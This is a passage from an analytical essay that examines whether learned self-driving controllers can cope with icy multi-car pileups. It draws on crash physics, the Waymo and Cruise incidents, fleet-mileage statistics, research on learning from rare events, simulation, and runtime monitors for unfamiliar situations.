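Another vehicle can hit a crashed car and set it moving again, though a car that has stood still for a minute looks even easier to predict. If a 15-tonne lorry runs into a 1.5-tonne car at 15 m/s and the two slide on together, they set off at nearly 14 m/s and need about 95 metres to stop on the same ice. Nothing in the car's past movement indicates that this will happen. To predict it, a model has to take the lorry into account and assign a reasonable probability to a collision, even though its training data contain hardly any collisions.

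Debris poses a different problem. If a bumper is lying in the road, the car has to determine whether it can drive over it, and on ice, swerving may be more dangerous than hitting it. Other debris, such as a loose wheel or cargo sliding off a trailer, is still moving, and no driver controls it.

People also behave differently after a crash. Robert Swint, who runs a crash investigation firm, told Consumer Reports that in a number of pileups the people who died were those who had got out and walked around. Someone who gets out may step into a lane of moving traffic, go back for a passenger or run from an approaching lorry. A model trained on pedestrians on pavements and at crossings has little basis for predicting which they will do.

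### Sliding cars are partly easier to predict

A good objection to all this is that a driver can change her mind, but a car that has lost its grip mostly carries on in roughly the same direction and slows at about μg. For a car sliding at 15 m/s, a forecast based on this is accurate over short periods even when μ is uncertain. After two seconds, the car has travelled 29.0 metres if μ is 0.05 and 27.1 metres if it is 0.15, a difference of about two metres, or less than half a car's length.

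The objection is right about the next second or two, so a developer could add a separate forecast for sliding vehicles. The software would first have to detect the slide, perhaps from the angle between where the car points and where it moves. The forecast gets much worse further ahead. With a μ of 0.05, the same car slides for 229 metres before it stops, and with a μ of 0.15, it slides for 76 metres. If another vehicle stands between those distances, the software can't predict whether the sliding car will reach it.

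Collisions add uncertainty of their own. A hit to the centre of a car's rear pushes it forwards, but a hit half a metre to the side can also spin it. After several impacts, no method could predict precisely how the cars will move. The self-driving car therefore needs enough room for many possible outcomes, and it may have to start making room before the first impact.

### Braking with a lorry behind

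The right action for one car can cause a collision for another. With the grip Navin and colleagues measured on packed snow, a car can stop from 25 m/s in 91 metres, but a road-maintenance lorry needs 138 metres. Suppose such a lorry is following 50 metres behind a self-driving car, and the lorry's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

If the car brakes as hard as it can, the lorry needs a gap of 85 metres, because the driver's reaction takes up 37.5 metres and the difference in braking distance takes up 47.5. It has only 50 metres, so it hits the car. If the car brakes only as hard as the lorry can, a gap of 37.5 metres is enough to avoid a collision, but the car takes 138 metres to stop.

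Gentle braking is clearly better if the wreckage is 150 metres ahead. If it is 100 metres ahead, gentle braking would take the car into it at 47 km/h, with the lorry still approaching. Hard braking would avoid the wreckage, but the lorry would then hit the car from behind at about 45 km/h. Leaving the road may be better than either.

Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports gives similar advice to drivers with another vehicle close behind. If they come upon stopped traffic, they may be able to slow down and move onto the shoulder instead of braking in a panic. But in the same article, Swint warns people who have left their cars never to stand on the shoulder, because drivers may steer onto it to avoid the pileup and kill them.

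Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* uses police reports to describe a minor crash of this kind on a road in Chandler, Arizona, on 8 October 2020. A Waymo minivan in autonomous mode braked to a sudden stop for no apparent reason, and the pickup behind it swerved and clipped its rear. Nobody was hurt. The officer recorded that the minivan had stopped in traffic and that the pickup was going too fast for the conditions. The minivan's software is now several generations old. On ice, the pickup's driver could hardly have swerved at all.

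A learned planner can account for the traffic behind if the car detects it and training penalises crashes between other vehicles as well as the car's own. Recorded driving offers few examples to learn from, because drivers seldom have to choose between hitting one vehicle and being in another's path.

### Two Waymos and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

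Both impacts happened at low relative speed. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car was carrying passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo concluded that its software had incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion because of the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its filing with NHTSA, explains that the pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, which kept the pickup at an angle to the tow truck.

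Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the crashes and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles, all with the fault.

This is the clearest public example of a prediction system failing because a vehicle was moving in a direction it wasn't pointing. A car sliding sideways on ice has the same mismatch between heading and motion. But the pickup had been moving this way for some time, so a forecast that continued its recent motion would probably have been good enough. Neither document shows what path the software predicted or whether a learned model was at fault. The crashes are therefore evidence that unusual motion can cause prediction errors, but they don't prove that learning from data caused these errors.

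Cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation. If several of them arrived at a pileup one after another, a crash by the first would not make the next any less likely to crash unless someone warned the rest of the fleet. Human drivers also repeat each other's mistakes, as they did on Interstate 196, but they differ in how fast they drive, how closely they follow and how they react.

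### The pedestrian thrown in front of a Cruise car

The most serious case happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published a redacted version of the firm's report in January 2024. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used that report and a legal one from the same release to reconstruct the events.

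| Seconds before the taxi hit her | What happened | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing ahead | 9 km/h |
| 5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and continues into the Nissan's | 22 km/h |
| 4.8 | The taxi's forecasts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | – |
| 4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in front of the Nissan | – |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 28 km/h |
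| 2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently | – |
| 0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 30 km/h |
| 0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 31 km/h |

The taxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned prediction model had forecast that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The forecast was correct, but the taxi was therefore going faster when something unexpected happened.

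Next, the software failed to account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, even though it had forecast movements for both that could have led to one. It did not slow down even after the Nissan hit her. Koopman's later *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists this failure to recognise an imminent collision in the next lane. The published material doesn't establish whether the failure came from a learned model or from the way engineers had combined the forecasts.

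Cruise describes the taxi's impact with the pedestrian as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the taxi would have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. A human driver could hardly have reacted in 0.78 seconds, but Exponent also accepted that some drivers would have braked or steered away in such a situation. Cruise employees had called it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision.

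Ice would have changed the answer to that dispute. At 30 km/h with a μ of 0.1, the taxi would have needed about 35 metres to stop, so braking when the pedestrian was 6.6 metres ahead would have been far too late. By a rough calculation from the speeds in Koopman's timeline, braking when the Nissan hit her would also have been too late, because the taxi needed 32 metres and had about 23. If it had braked when the two forecasts first indicated a collision, it would have stopped in 21 metres with about 37 available. On a slippery road, a car needs to anticipate that two other road users may collide, because even a fast reaction to the collision may come too late.

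The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Exponent found that a mapping error contributed, because the map did not show that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

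The taxi stopped again only because one of its front wheels was spinning against her body, and the software treated this as a fault in the car's movement. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. In a pileup on ice, a spinning wheel would be normal, and so a much weaker sign of a problem.

One safeguard worked even though the software no longer recognised a pedestrian in front of the taxi. The software still detected that something was in the road and braked in case this was a person. The braking came too late to prevent the impact, and it did not prevent the dragging.

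Koopman relied on reports that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, and he recommends assuming that they present the company favourably. The evidence is still good support for the narrow conclusion that a crash between two other road users created a situation the software misread, both before and after the car's own collision, on a city street at 30 km/h.

### Teslas at crash scenes

On 24 November 2022, a Tesla on the San Francisco Bay Bridge moved into the left lane and slowed sharply. Cars behind ran into it and each other in an eight-car crash that injured nine people. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was engaged. Police could not confirm this at the scene, but data that Tesla later submitted to NHTSA indicated that a driver-assistance system had been active within 30 seconds of the crash. This makes the driver's account more credible, but it does not establish that the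 software made the car change lanes or brake, or explain why the driver did not override it by pressing the accelerator.

The crash would in any case be an example of braking that endangers the traffic behind. Tesla's older Autopilot system provides closer examples of a car meeting a pileup already in progress. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that NHTSA documented at least 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes, despite flares, cones and flashing lights. Autopilot required a person to supervise it, so the drivers failed as well as the software. These crashes show that a car can drive into a well-marked crash scene even on a road with good grip.

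### When another driver hits a stopped robotaxi

Other multi-car crashes are much weaker evidence. Westword (2026) reported that in Denver on 27 August 2026, a human driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into the back of a stopped, empty Waymo. The two drivers claimed the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no reason. Waymo replied that its car had stopped for a pedestrian waiting to cross, though one of the drivers said nobody was crossing. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash.

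A crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 was far more violent. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that one person suffered life-threatening injuries. *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* describes surveillance footage of a truck hitting stopped Waymos at an intersection at high speed. Police were still investigating, but thought speed had played a part. In nearby Tempe in January of that year, a driver ran a red light and hit another car, and the impact pushed both cars into two Waymos, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*.

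It would be unfair to blame the software for such crashes, since a car waiting at a red light is not at fault and few human drivers could have escaped the truck. The crashes also don't show that driverless cars cope well with multi-car collisions, because the Waymos did not have to maneuver around anything.

They do resemble one part of a pileup. On Interstate 196, Mata stopped safely, then moved again because he expected someone to hit him. To do the same, a driverless car would have to predict that an approaching driver won't stop, and do so early enough to move somewhere safer. None of the reports from Denver, Phoenix or Tempe indicates whether the Waymos detected the danger behind or beside them.

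### The missing case

There appears to be no public report, up to December 2026, of a driverless car caught in an icy pileup. The coverage of the Interstate 196 pileup mentions none. Driverless cars have driven so little in snow without a person on board that they have had few chances to be in one, so the lack of reports doesn't show that they handle pileups well.

Premise 2 therefore rests on mechanics and analogy. The mechanics are solid. On the snow in the example, one impact ahead raises the gap a car needs from 12.5 metres to as much as 172, and driving skill can't make up for a gap that is too short. The analogies are less exact. The Phoenix pickup moved oddly but steadily, the Cruise crash involved one pedestrian and two vehicles on a city street, and neither involved ice or a continuing stream of traffic from behind. These incidents make it plausible that software would misjudge a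 pileup, but they can't show how often, or how much better a system trained on thousands of pileups would perform.

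## Whether more data or simulation can cover rare events

Premise 3 is that icy multi-car collisions are too rare for a learned controller to gain enough experience of them from more data. A developer could try to refute this by driving enough miles to encounter them, or by simulating them.

### How many miles a safety claim takes

Suppose failures happen independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). If that chance is 5% and the fleet has indeed had no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives the distance they need:

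n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a required distance of about 275 million miles with no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

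In 2016 no developer had logged much more than 1.3 million autonomous miles. By February 2026 Waymo had driven nearly 200 million without a human driver, so a large fleet can now cover such distances. But the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out that the calculation assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. A major software update changes the car, and miles driven in Phoenix are weak evidence about a winter in Minneapolis.

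Testing for pileups takes far more driving. Suppose 1% of a fleet's miles are in snow and a car meets a pileup once in every 10 million snow miles. Both figures are invented to show how the rates combine. The fleet would meet one pileup per billion miles, or an average of 0.2 in 200 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car crashes in fewer than one pileup in ten, it would have to get through 29 in a row without crashing, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That would take about 29 billion miles of ordinary operation, or 290 million miles if the company drove only in snow.

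A company that sells cars to the public can collect recordings much faster. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cameras covers about 3.2 million vehicles. If each of them drove 10,000 miles a year and saved whatever was unusual, the fleet would drive 32 billion miles a year and, at the same invented rates, record about 32 pileups. Tesla has proposed finding such moments with shadow mode, which compares what the human driver does with what the software would have done. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) notes that the literature gives no details of how it works.

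Data from thirty-two real pileups a year would be valuable for training, since it would show how vehicles slide and what people do after a crash. It would be much less useful for testing the software, because a person was driving and the software's own actions might have led to a different outcome.

### Why rare examples are hard to learn from

Recordings of rare events are hard to find, and those that are found affect few of the small steps that make up training. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on each one, and applies the average change. If one example in a million is safety-critical and a batch holds 512 examples, a critical one appears in about one batch in 2,000, and ordinary driving alone determines the other steps.

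Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity. They compare an estimate of the average change that uses every example with one that counts only the safety-critical examples and sets the contribution of the rest to zero. If the contributions from ordinary driving average to zero, both estimates are correct on average. But when critical examples make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, so the typical error is at least a thousand times as large.

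Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so an event that is ten times rarer has ten times the variance. Their theorem assumes that ordinary examples change the model as much as critical ones do, which they say is closest to true at the start of training. Once a model handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should change it very little.

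Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, explain why that might not happen. They write for Mobileye, a company that competes with developers who rely on end-to-end learning. A driver on an open road can often do either of two things safely, such as changing lanes or staying put. A model that gives each a probability of 50% may be exactly right, yet every recording shows only one choice and pulls the model towards it. These pulls cancel out slowly, and in the meantime they drown out the lesson from a rare event. In their simplified network, learning an event with frequency p takes at least about

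1 / (d · p²)

training steps, where d is the number of dimensions in the input. An event that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps.

The result comes from a network with a single hidden layer. Here p is the event's frequency in the training data, which engineers can raise by repeating rare examples. But according to Liu and Feng, existing methods for rebalancing perception data usually handle imbalances below a thousand to one, while the imbalance in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to one.

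Engineers also have to decide what counts as a critical example. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2022) explained that crashes alone may not be enough, because the model also needs near misses. On Interstate 196, a recording of the pickup that stopped in time would have been as useful as a recording of the cars that failed to stop. As a fleet's driving improves, it also produces fewer crashes and near misses to learn from.

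### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

An icy pileup is only one of the rare events a car can encounter. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) used a calculation to show why the number of different rare events matters. He imagined two worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and a developer tests for a billion miles and fixes everything that goes wrong.

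| | World with 100 kinds of surprise | World with 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

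In the second world, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful fixes make the car about 1% better. Koopman calls this kind of distribution heavy-tailed. Each event is so unlikely that nobody prepares for it, but together they account for nearly all the remaining danger. On his slide about the real world, Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

A developer could count repeats in its test log to find out whether almost all the surprises its cars meet are of kinds seen before or almost all are new. The share of logged surprises whose kind appears exactly once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. If the developer published this share, outsiders could judge the remaining danger better than they can from total mileage.

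Liu and Feng disagree with the emphasis on the tail. They argue that the main difficulty is that dangerous situations are rare in a very complex environment, and that the shape of the distribution is not essential. Both problems affect icy pileups, which are rare as a group and differ greatly from one another.

Koopman's calculation assumes that fixing one kind of surprise doesn't help with any others. That is too pessimistic for a model that generalises, like the one that followed a simulated snowy road after training only on summer roads. If each fix also worked for 99 similar kinds, fixing the thousand kinds found in testing could cover all 100,000.

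In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says that retraining may not fix even the problem it targets, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior harder to remove, but calls this speculation. He thinks it will take at least a decade to catch enough rare events, if anyone can do it at all.

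Rare driving events may follow a more regular pattern than this suggests. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a curve with only one or two parameters fits risky driving in recordings from several continents, including the rarest and most dangerous behavior. A developer could use such a curve to estimate how often dangerous moments occur without waiting for all of them to happen. The curve would not show how the car should respond in those moments, and one fitted on roads with good grip might not apply to ice.

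### What the scaling laws measured

The best published evidence for relying on scale comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes to predict the movements of up to eight road users at once. Each model used five seconds of history to predict the next eleven seconds. The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, including at busy intersections, in construction zones, on freeways and around emergency vehicles.

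Baniodeh and colleagues found that prediction error fell roughly as a power law as they increased the computation used in training, which lets a developer forecast the error of a larger training run. They also found that the best use of ten times the computation is to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same level of computation, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a model may need this much data to learn the less common kinds of driving.

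They then tested whether lower prediction error meant better driving. After brief further training, each model drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among road users that either replayed recordings or were controlled by learned models. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it covered much more or much less of its route than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell as computation increased. This is an important result in favour of scale, because earlier studies had often found that better prediction scores did not lead to better closed-loop driving.

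This result still describes averages. Baniodeh and colleagues chose interesting and varied closed-loop tests and reported prediction errors separately for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but they did not score rare events or snow separately. Their failure count also combines collisions with runs in which the car drove too slowly or too fast. At the invented rate of one pileup per billion miles, there is about a 1 in 180 chance that 5.6 million miles include even one. The curves could therefore keep falling even if the models learned nothing about pileups.

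The curves also began to flatten, and they fit better with an added constant that more computation cannot remove. Baniodeh and colleagues can't yet tell whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits in their data and the models' inputs. They also caution that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

A smaller finding supports the case that more data could help with pileups. Models trained only on the movements of other road users could predict the path of Waymo's own car reasonably well, and ten observed miles were as useful as two or three miles of demonstration by a safety driver. A single car recording a pileup like the one on Interstate 196 could capture dozens of drivers trying to stop. Such recordings would be even more useful if Wayve is right that one model for the whole task adapts more easily to new conditions.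 Baniodeh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found large gains from giving rare scenarios a bigger share of the training data.

### Producing rare events in simulation

Engineers can create a pileup in a simulator whenever they want one. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a car following another that may brake abruptly. If testers sample randomly from normal driving, they may use almost all their tests on cases in which nothing happens. They want to concentrate on the dangerous cases and still find out how often failures occur in normal driving.

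Importance sampling estimates how often rare events happen by making them common in simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose a car ahead stops dead in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car behind hits it in 20% of those cases. In 1,000 ordinary simulated encounters, testers will probably see no crash. If the simulator makes the car ahead stop dead in one encounter out of ten, 1,000 encounters contain about 100 such stops and 20 crashes. The stops are now 1,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The total is 0.02 crashes in 1,000 encounters, or one in 50,000, which is the correct rate.

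The correction becomes unstable when many vehicles act at once. If the simulator makes an unusual action ten times as likely for each of ten drivers, a run in which all ten do it counts for one ten-billionth of an ordinary run. The estimate may then depend almost entirely on a few runs with large weights. Liu and Feng say that many existing methods therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects, which rules out most pileups. They and their colleagues developed dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains a model on only the safety-critical moments to make the surrounding traffic behave dangerously. They report that it greatly reduces the variance. The method finds weaknesses in a driving system, but engineers still have to fix them.

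Generative world models can also produce the images for simulation. Waymo's simulator, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a model that Google DeepMind trained on a large, varied set of videos. The simulator produces camera images and matching lidar data for scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. Engineers can place other road users, change the weather with a written instruction, or have the car take a different action and see what happens. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a broken-down lorry blocking the road and facing the wrong way. Google DeepMind has since introduced Genie 4, which it calls its most realistic world model yet.

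The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it, and one of Waymo's examples comes from Norway. This could matter a great deal for premise 3, because pileups are extremely rare in any one fleet's logs, but drivers and bystanders have filmed many of them. A developer could convert those videos, vary the position of each vehicle and test its software on thousands of versions.

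### What a simulated pileup has to get right

A simulated pileup is only useful if its tyres, sensors and drivers are realistic. Suppose the simulated ice has a friction coefficient of 0.3 and the real ice has one of 0.1. At 50 km/h, a car needs 33 metres to stop in the simulator and 98 metres on the road. A controller that learned to brake just in time in the simulator will hit the wreckage on the real road, and more training in the same simulator will not correct the error.

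Waymo's announcement describes realistic images and lidar data but does not explain how the simulated car's tyres grip the road. A model trained on videos has many examples of cars sliding on snow, but a video rarely records how hard the driver was braking or how slippery the surface was. Waymo may well combine the generated scenes with a separate model of the car's motion. If so, the motion model is the part that would need checking on ice.

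Engineers have to simulate the sensors just as carefully. Older simulators left out the snow that settles on cars, and Waymo's announcement doesn't mention radar. Simulated drivers are harder to get right, because a model trained on orderly traffic produces drivers who brake in time and keep their distance. If engineers script panicked driving instead, the car learns to handle panic as they imagine it. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulated behaviour can make a car seem either safer or more dangerous than it is.

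In his 2018 talk, Koopman objected that simulation tests only what engineers have thought of. The objection is strong in general but weak for icy pileups, which any winter driver can imagine. Engineers may still overlook details, such as a spinning wheel that the software wrongly flags as a fault. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that fixing software until it passes a fixed set of simulations removes only the faults that those simulations reveal. A slightly different pileup may reveal another. Testing the software on simulated pileups that were not used in development helps, but pileups from the same simulator share its mistakes about ice.

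Checking a simulator is difficult, but a developer can do it in months rather than spend centuries driving a billion miles. The developer can compare simulated braking with real braking on each test-track surface, and simulated sensor data with real data from the same snowfall. The developer can also reconstruct a real pileup from videos and the crashed vehicles' data recorders, then see whether the simulated vehicles slide as far as the real ones did.

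Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Developers can train on pileups even though they are rare on the road, because customer cars, other people's videos and simulation can all supply examples. But pileups are too rare for road mileage alone to show that the training worked. The rest of the evidence has to come from simulation, and it is only as good as the checks on the simulator. Until a developer has checked the simulator for icy conditions, people have no good reason to depend on the result, and the argument needs only this weaker claim from the premise.

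### The safety record so far

Driverless cars already have a good record, and a developer could argue that this record should count for more than doubts about one rare event. The strongest independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Because companies have to report much smaller incidents than ordinary drivers do, the researchers read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash.

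Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

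The announcement gives no confidence intervals, but a rough one can be calculated from the count of 64 crashes. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range is about 49 to 82 crashes, or a rate 60% to 76% below the human one. The lower rate is therefore very unlikely to be luck. The range leaves out any errors in judging which crashes were serious enough to count, though these may have made Waymo look worse by comparison, since people fail to report about half of their crashes. The data can't support the same conclusion about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about one death in 100 million miles.

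Waymo's record on rear-end crashes is directly relevant to pileups. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, which suggests that they keep a safe distance and react quickly. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often than they did with human-driven cars. On a road with good grip, a car can do much more to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead than to avoid being hit from behind.

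Hardly any of those 50 million miles can have been on snow or ice, because snow almost never settles on the streets of Phoenix, Los Angeles or San Francisco, and Austin gets it only occasionally. The record is therefore good evidence of how the cars drive in four mild cities, but it provides almost no evidence of how they drive on ice. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied.

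Human drivers rarely encounter pileups either. At the invented rate, someone who drives 800,000 miles in a lifetime would have about one chance in 1,250 of encountering one. Liu and Feng also point out that people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, so a shortage of examples need not prevent a driver from learning. Koopman explains that people often get through unfamiliar situations by noticing that something is wrong and slowing down to gain time. Many of the drivers on Interstate 196 didn't slow down enough, and a driverless car could do better than they did even if it had never encountered a pileup. A driver can sometimes manage without such experience, but only tests in winter conditions can show whether a learned controller can.

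A fair winter comparison would match driverless cars and human drivers by road, hour and surface as well as by city. It would have to count the trips that a company cancels because of snow. Otherwise it would compare driverless cars in easier conditions with human drivers in harder ones. It would also need the miles driven on snow and on ice, which neither police reports nor total mileage provide.

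It is possible to drive enough miles in snow to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Suppose human drivers crash about eight times per million miles on snow, twice the rate in the IIHS study, and driverless cars crash half as often. After a million snow miles, driverless cars would have about four crashes and human drivers about eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After five million, the counts would be about 20 and 40, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, so it would need perhaps a hundred times as many.

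Even five million snow miles would include, on average, half a pileup at the invented rate. Comparing pileup risk would therefore require measuring what drivers do beforehand, such as how fast they drive relative to how far they can see, how much room they leave on ice, and how often their wheels begin to slip.

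## Whether the car can tell that a situation is unfamiliar

Premise 4 is that a car with a learned controller cannot reliably recognise that it is in an icy multi-car collision. Engineers try to help cars detect unfamiliar situations with a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the car drives and warns or intervenes when the main system looks unreliable.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and dangerous

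An input is unfamiliar if the training data contain little or nothing like it. A prediction is uncertain if the model spreads its probability over several outcomes, or if models trained on the same data disagree. A situation is dangerous if the car is likely to hurt someone unless it changes what it is doing. Most monitors use unfamiliarity or uncertainty as a proxy for danger, but any of the three can occur without the others.

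A lorry loaded with fairground horses may be unlike anything in the training data. If the lorry stays in its lane, the car can still predict its path confidently and pass it safely.

A car is waiting at a junction in a lane that allows drivers to go straight on or turn right. The model gives each option a probability of 50%. The scene is familiar because the model has trained on thousands of such cars, and it isn't dangerous because the car is standing still.

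Black ice that looks like wet asphalt is dangerous, but a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images or uncertain predictions does not detect it. The image matches thousands of wet roads in the training data, and the model predicts with high confidence that the brakes will work as usual.

The wreckage beyond the rise is easier to detect as unfamiliar than the ice on the way up to it. Both are dangerous, but a lorry lying across two lanes with people walking around it is also unusual and hard to predict once it is in view, and the ice is neither.

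### How monitors work

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used disagreement among an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task.

1. Engineers train several models on the same recordings, each from a different random start.
2. On the road, model k gives each candidate path y a score, log qₖ(y | x), which is higher the more likely an expert would be to drive that path in scene x.
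3. The monitor calculates the variance of the scores. In familiar scenes the recordings have pushed all the models towards similar scores, so the variance is low. In an unfamiliar scene each model extrapolates in its own way, and the variance rises.

Filos and colleagues also used the scores to choose a path. Their most cautious planner rates each path by the lowest score any model gives it, then picks the path with the highest rating. Here are some invented scores for the snow scene.

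| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left past the lorry | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Steer right onto the shoulder | −8 | −1 | −6 | −8 | 8.7 |
| Brake in lane | −3 | −4 | −5 | −5 | 0.7 |

A planner using only model 1 would steer left and one using only model 2 would steer right, but the cautious planner brakes. The models disagree sharply about both swerves but hardly at all about braking, so a monitor that checked only the chosen path would detect little disagreement to trigger an alarm.

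On recordings of city driving, this planner predicted the expert's path somewhat better than a single model of the same type. The average error fell from 3.64 to 3.29 metres in Boston, and the error at the end of the path fell from 8.91 to 8.09 metres in Singapore. Because these were recordings, the planner's choices had no effect on what happened next. Filos and colleagues also built CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving scenes unlike the training data, and report that their planners did better on it than every other method they tried. They claim only that the method detects and recovers from "some distribution shifts".

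This method fails on ice in two ways. Models all trained on wet asphalt will give matching but wrong predictions on black ice. Filos and colleagues also assume that a separate controller can turn any planned path into steering and braking, but on ice the models could agree on a sensible path that the tyres cannot follow. In one version of the method, too much disagreement triggers a request for help from an expert driver, but on the rise the expert would have less than four seconds to answer.

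Another type of monitor measures how far a scene lies from the training data. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, on the way to its output. Engineers record the average mᵢ and the typical spread sᵢ of each feature over the training images. For a new image with features zᵢ, a simple measure of distance is

D = √( Σ ((zᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)² )

They then set a threshold that, say, only 1% of held-out familiar images exceed. The method is fast because the network calculates the features anyway. But a network keeps mainly the features that helped with its training task, so two scenes that differ in some other way can be close together. The method may therefore flag the fairground horses but miss black ice, whose features fall in the middle of the training data.

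A monitor can also compare what the model predicted a moment ago with what then happened. This is the most promising method for ice, because the car's own motion depends on grip even when the image does not. Let rₜ be the latest prediction error, divided by its usual size. To avoid an alarm at every bump in the road, the monitor keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

The constant k allows for ordinary errors, and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Suppose the brakes should slow the car by 3 m/s every second, but on ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.09 they slow it by only 0.9 m/s. If the usual error is 0.5, the shortfall of 2.1 gives an r of 4.2. With k set to 1 and a threshold of 12, the monitor raises the alarm at the fourth reading. At ten readings a second, a car doing 100 km/h has travelled 11 metres by then.

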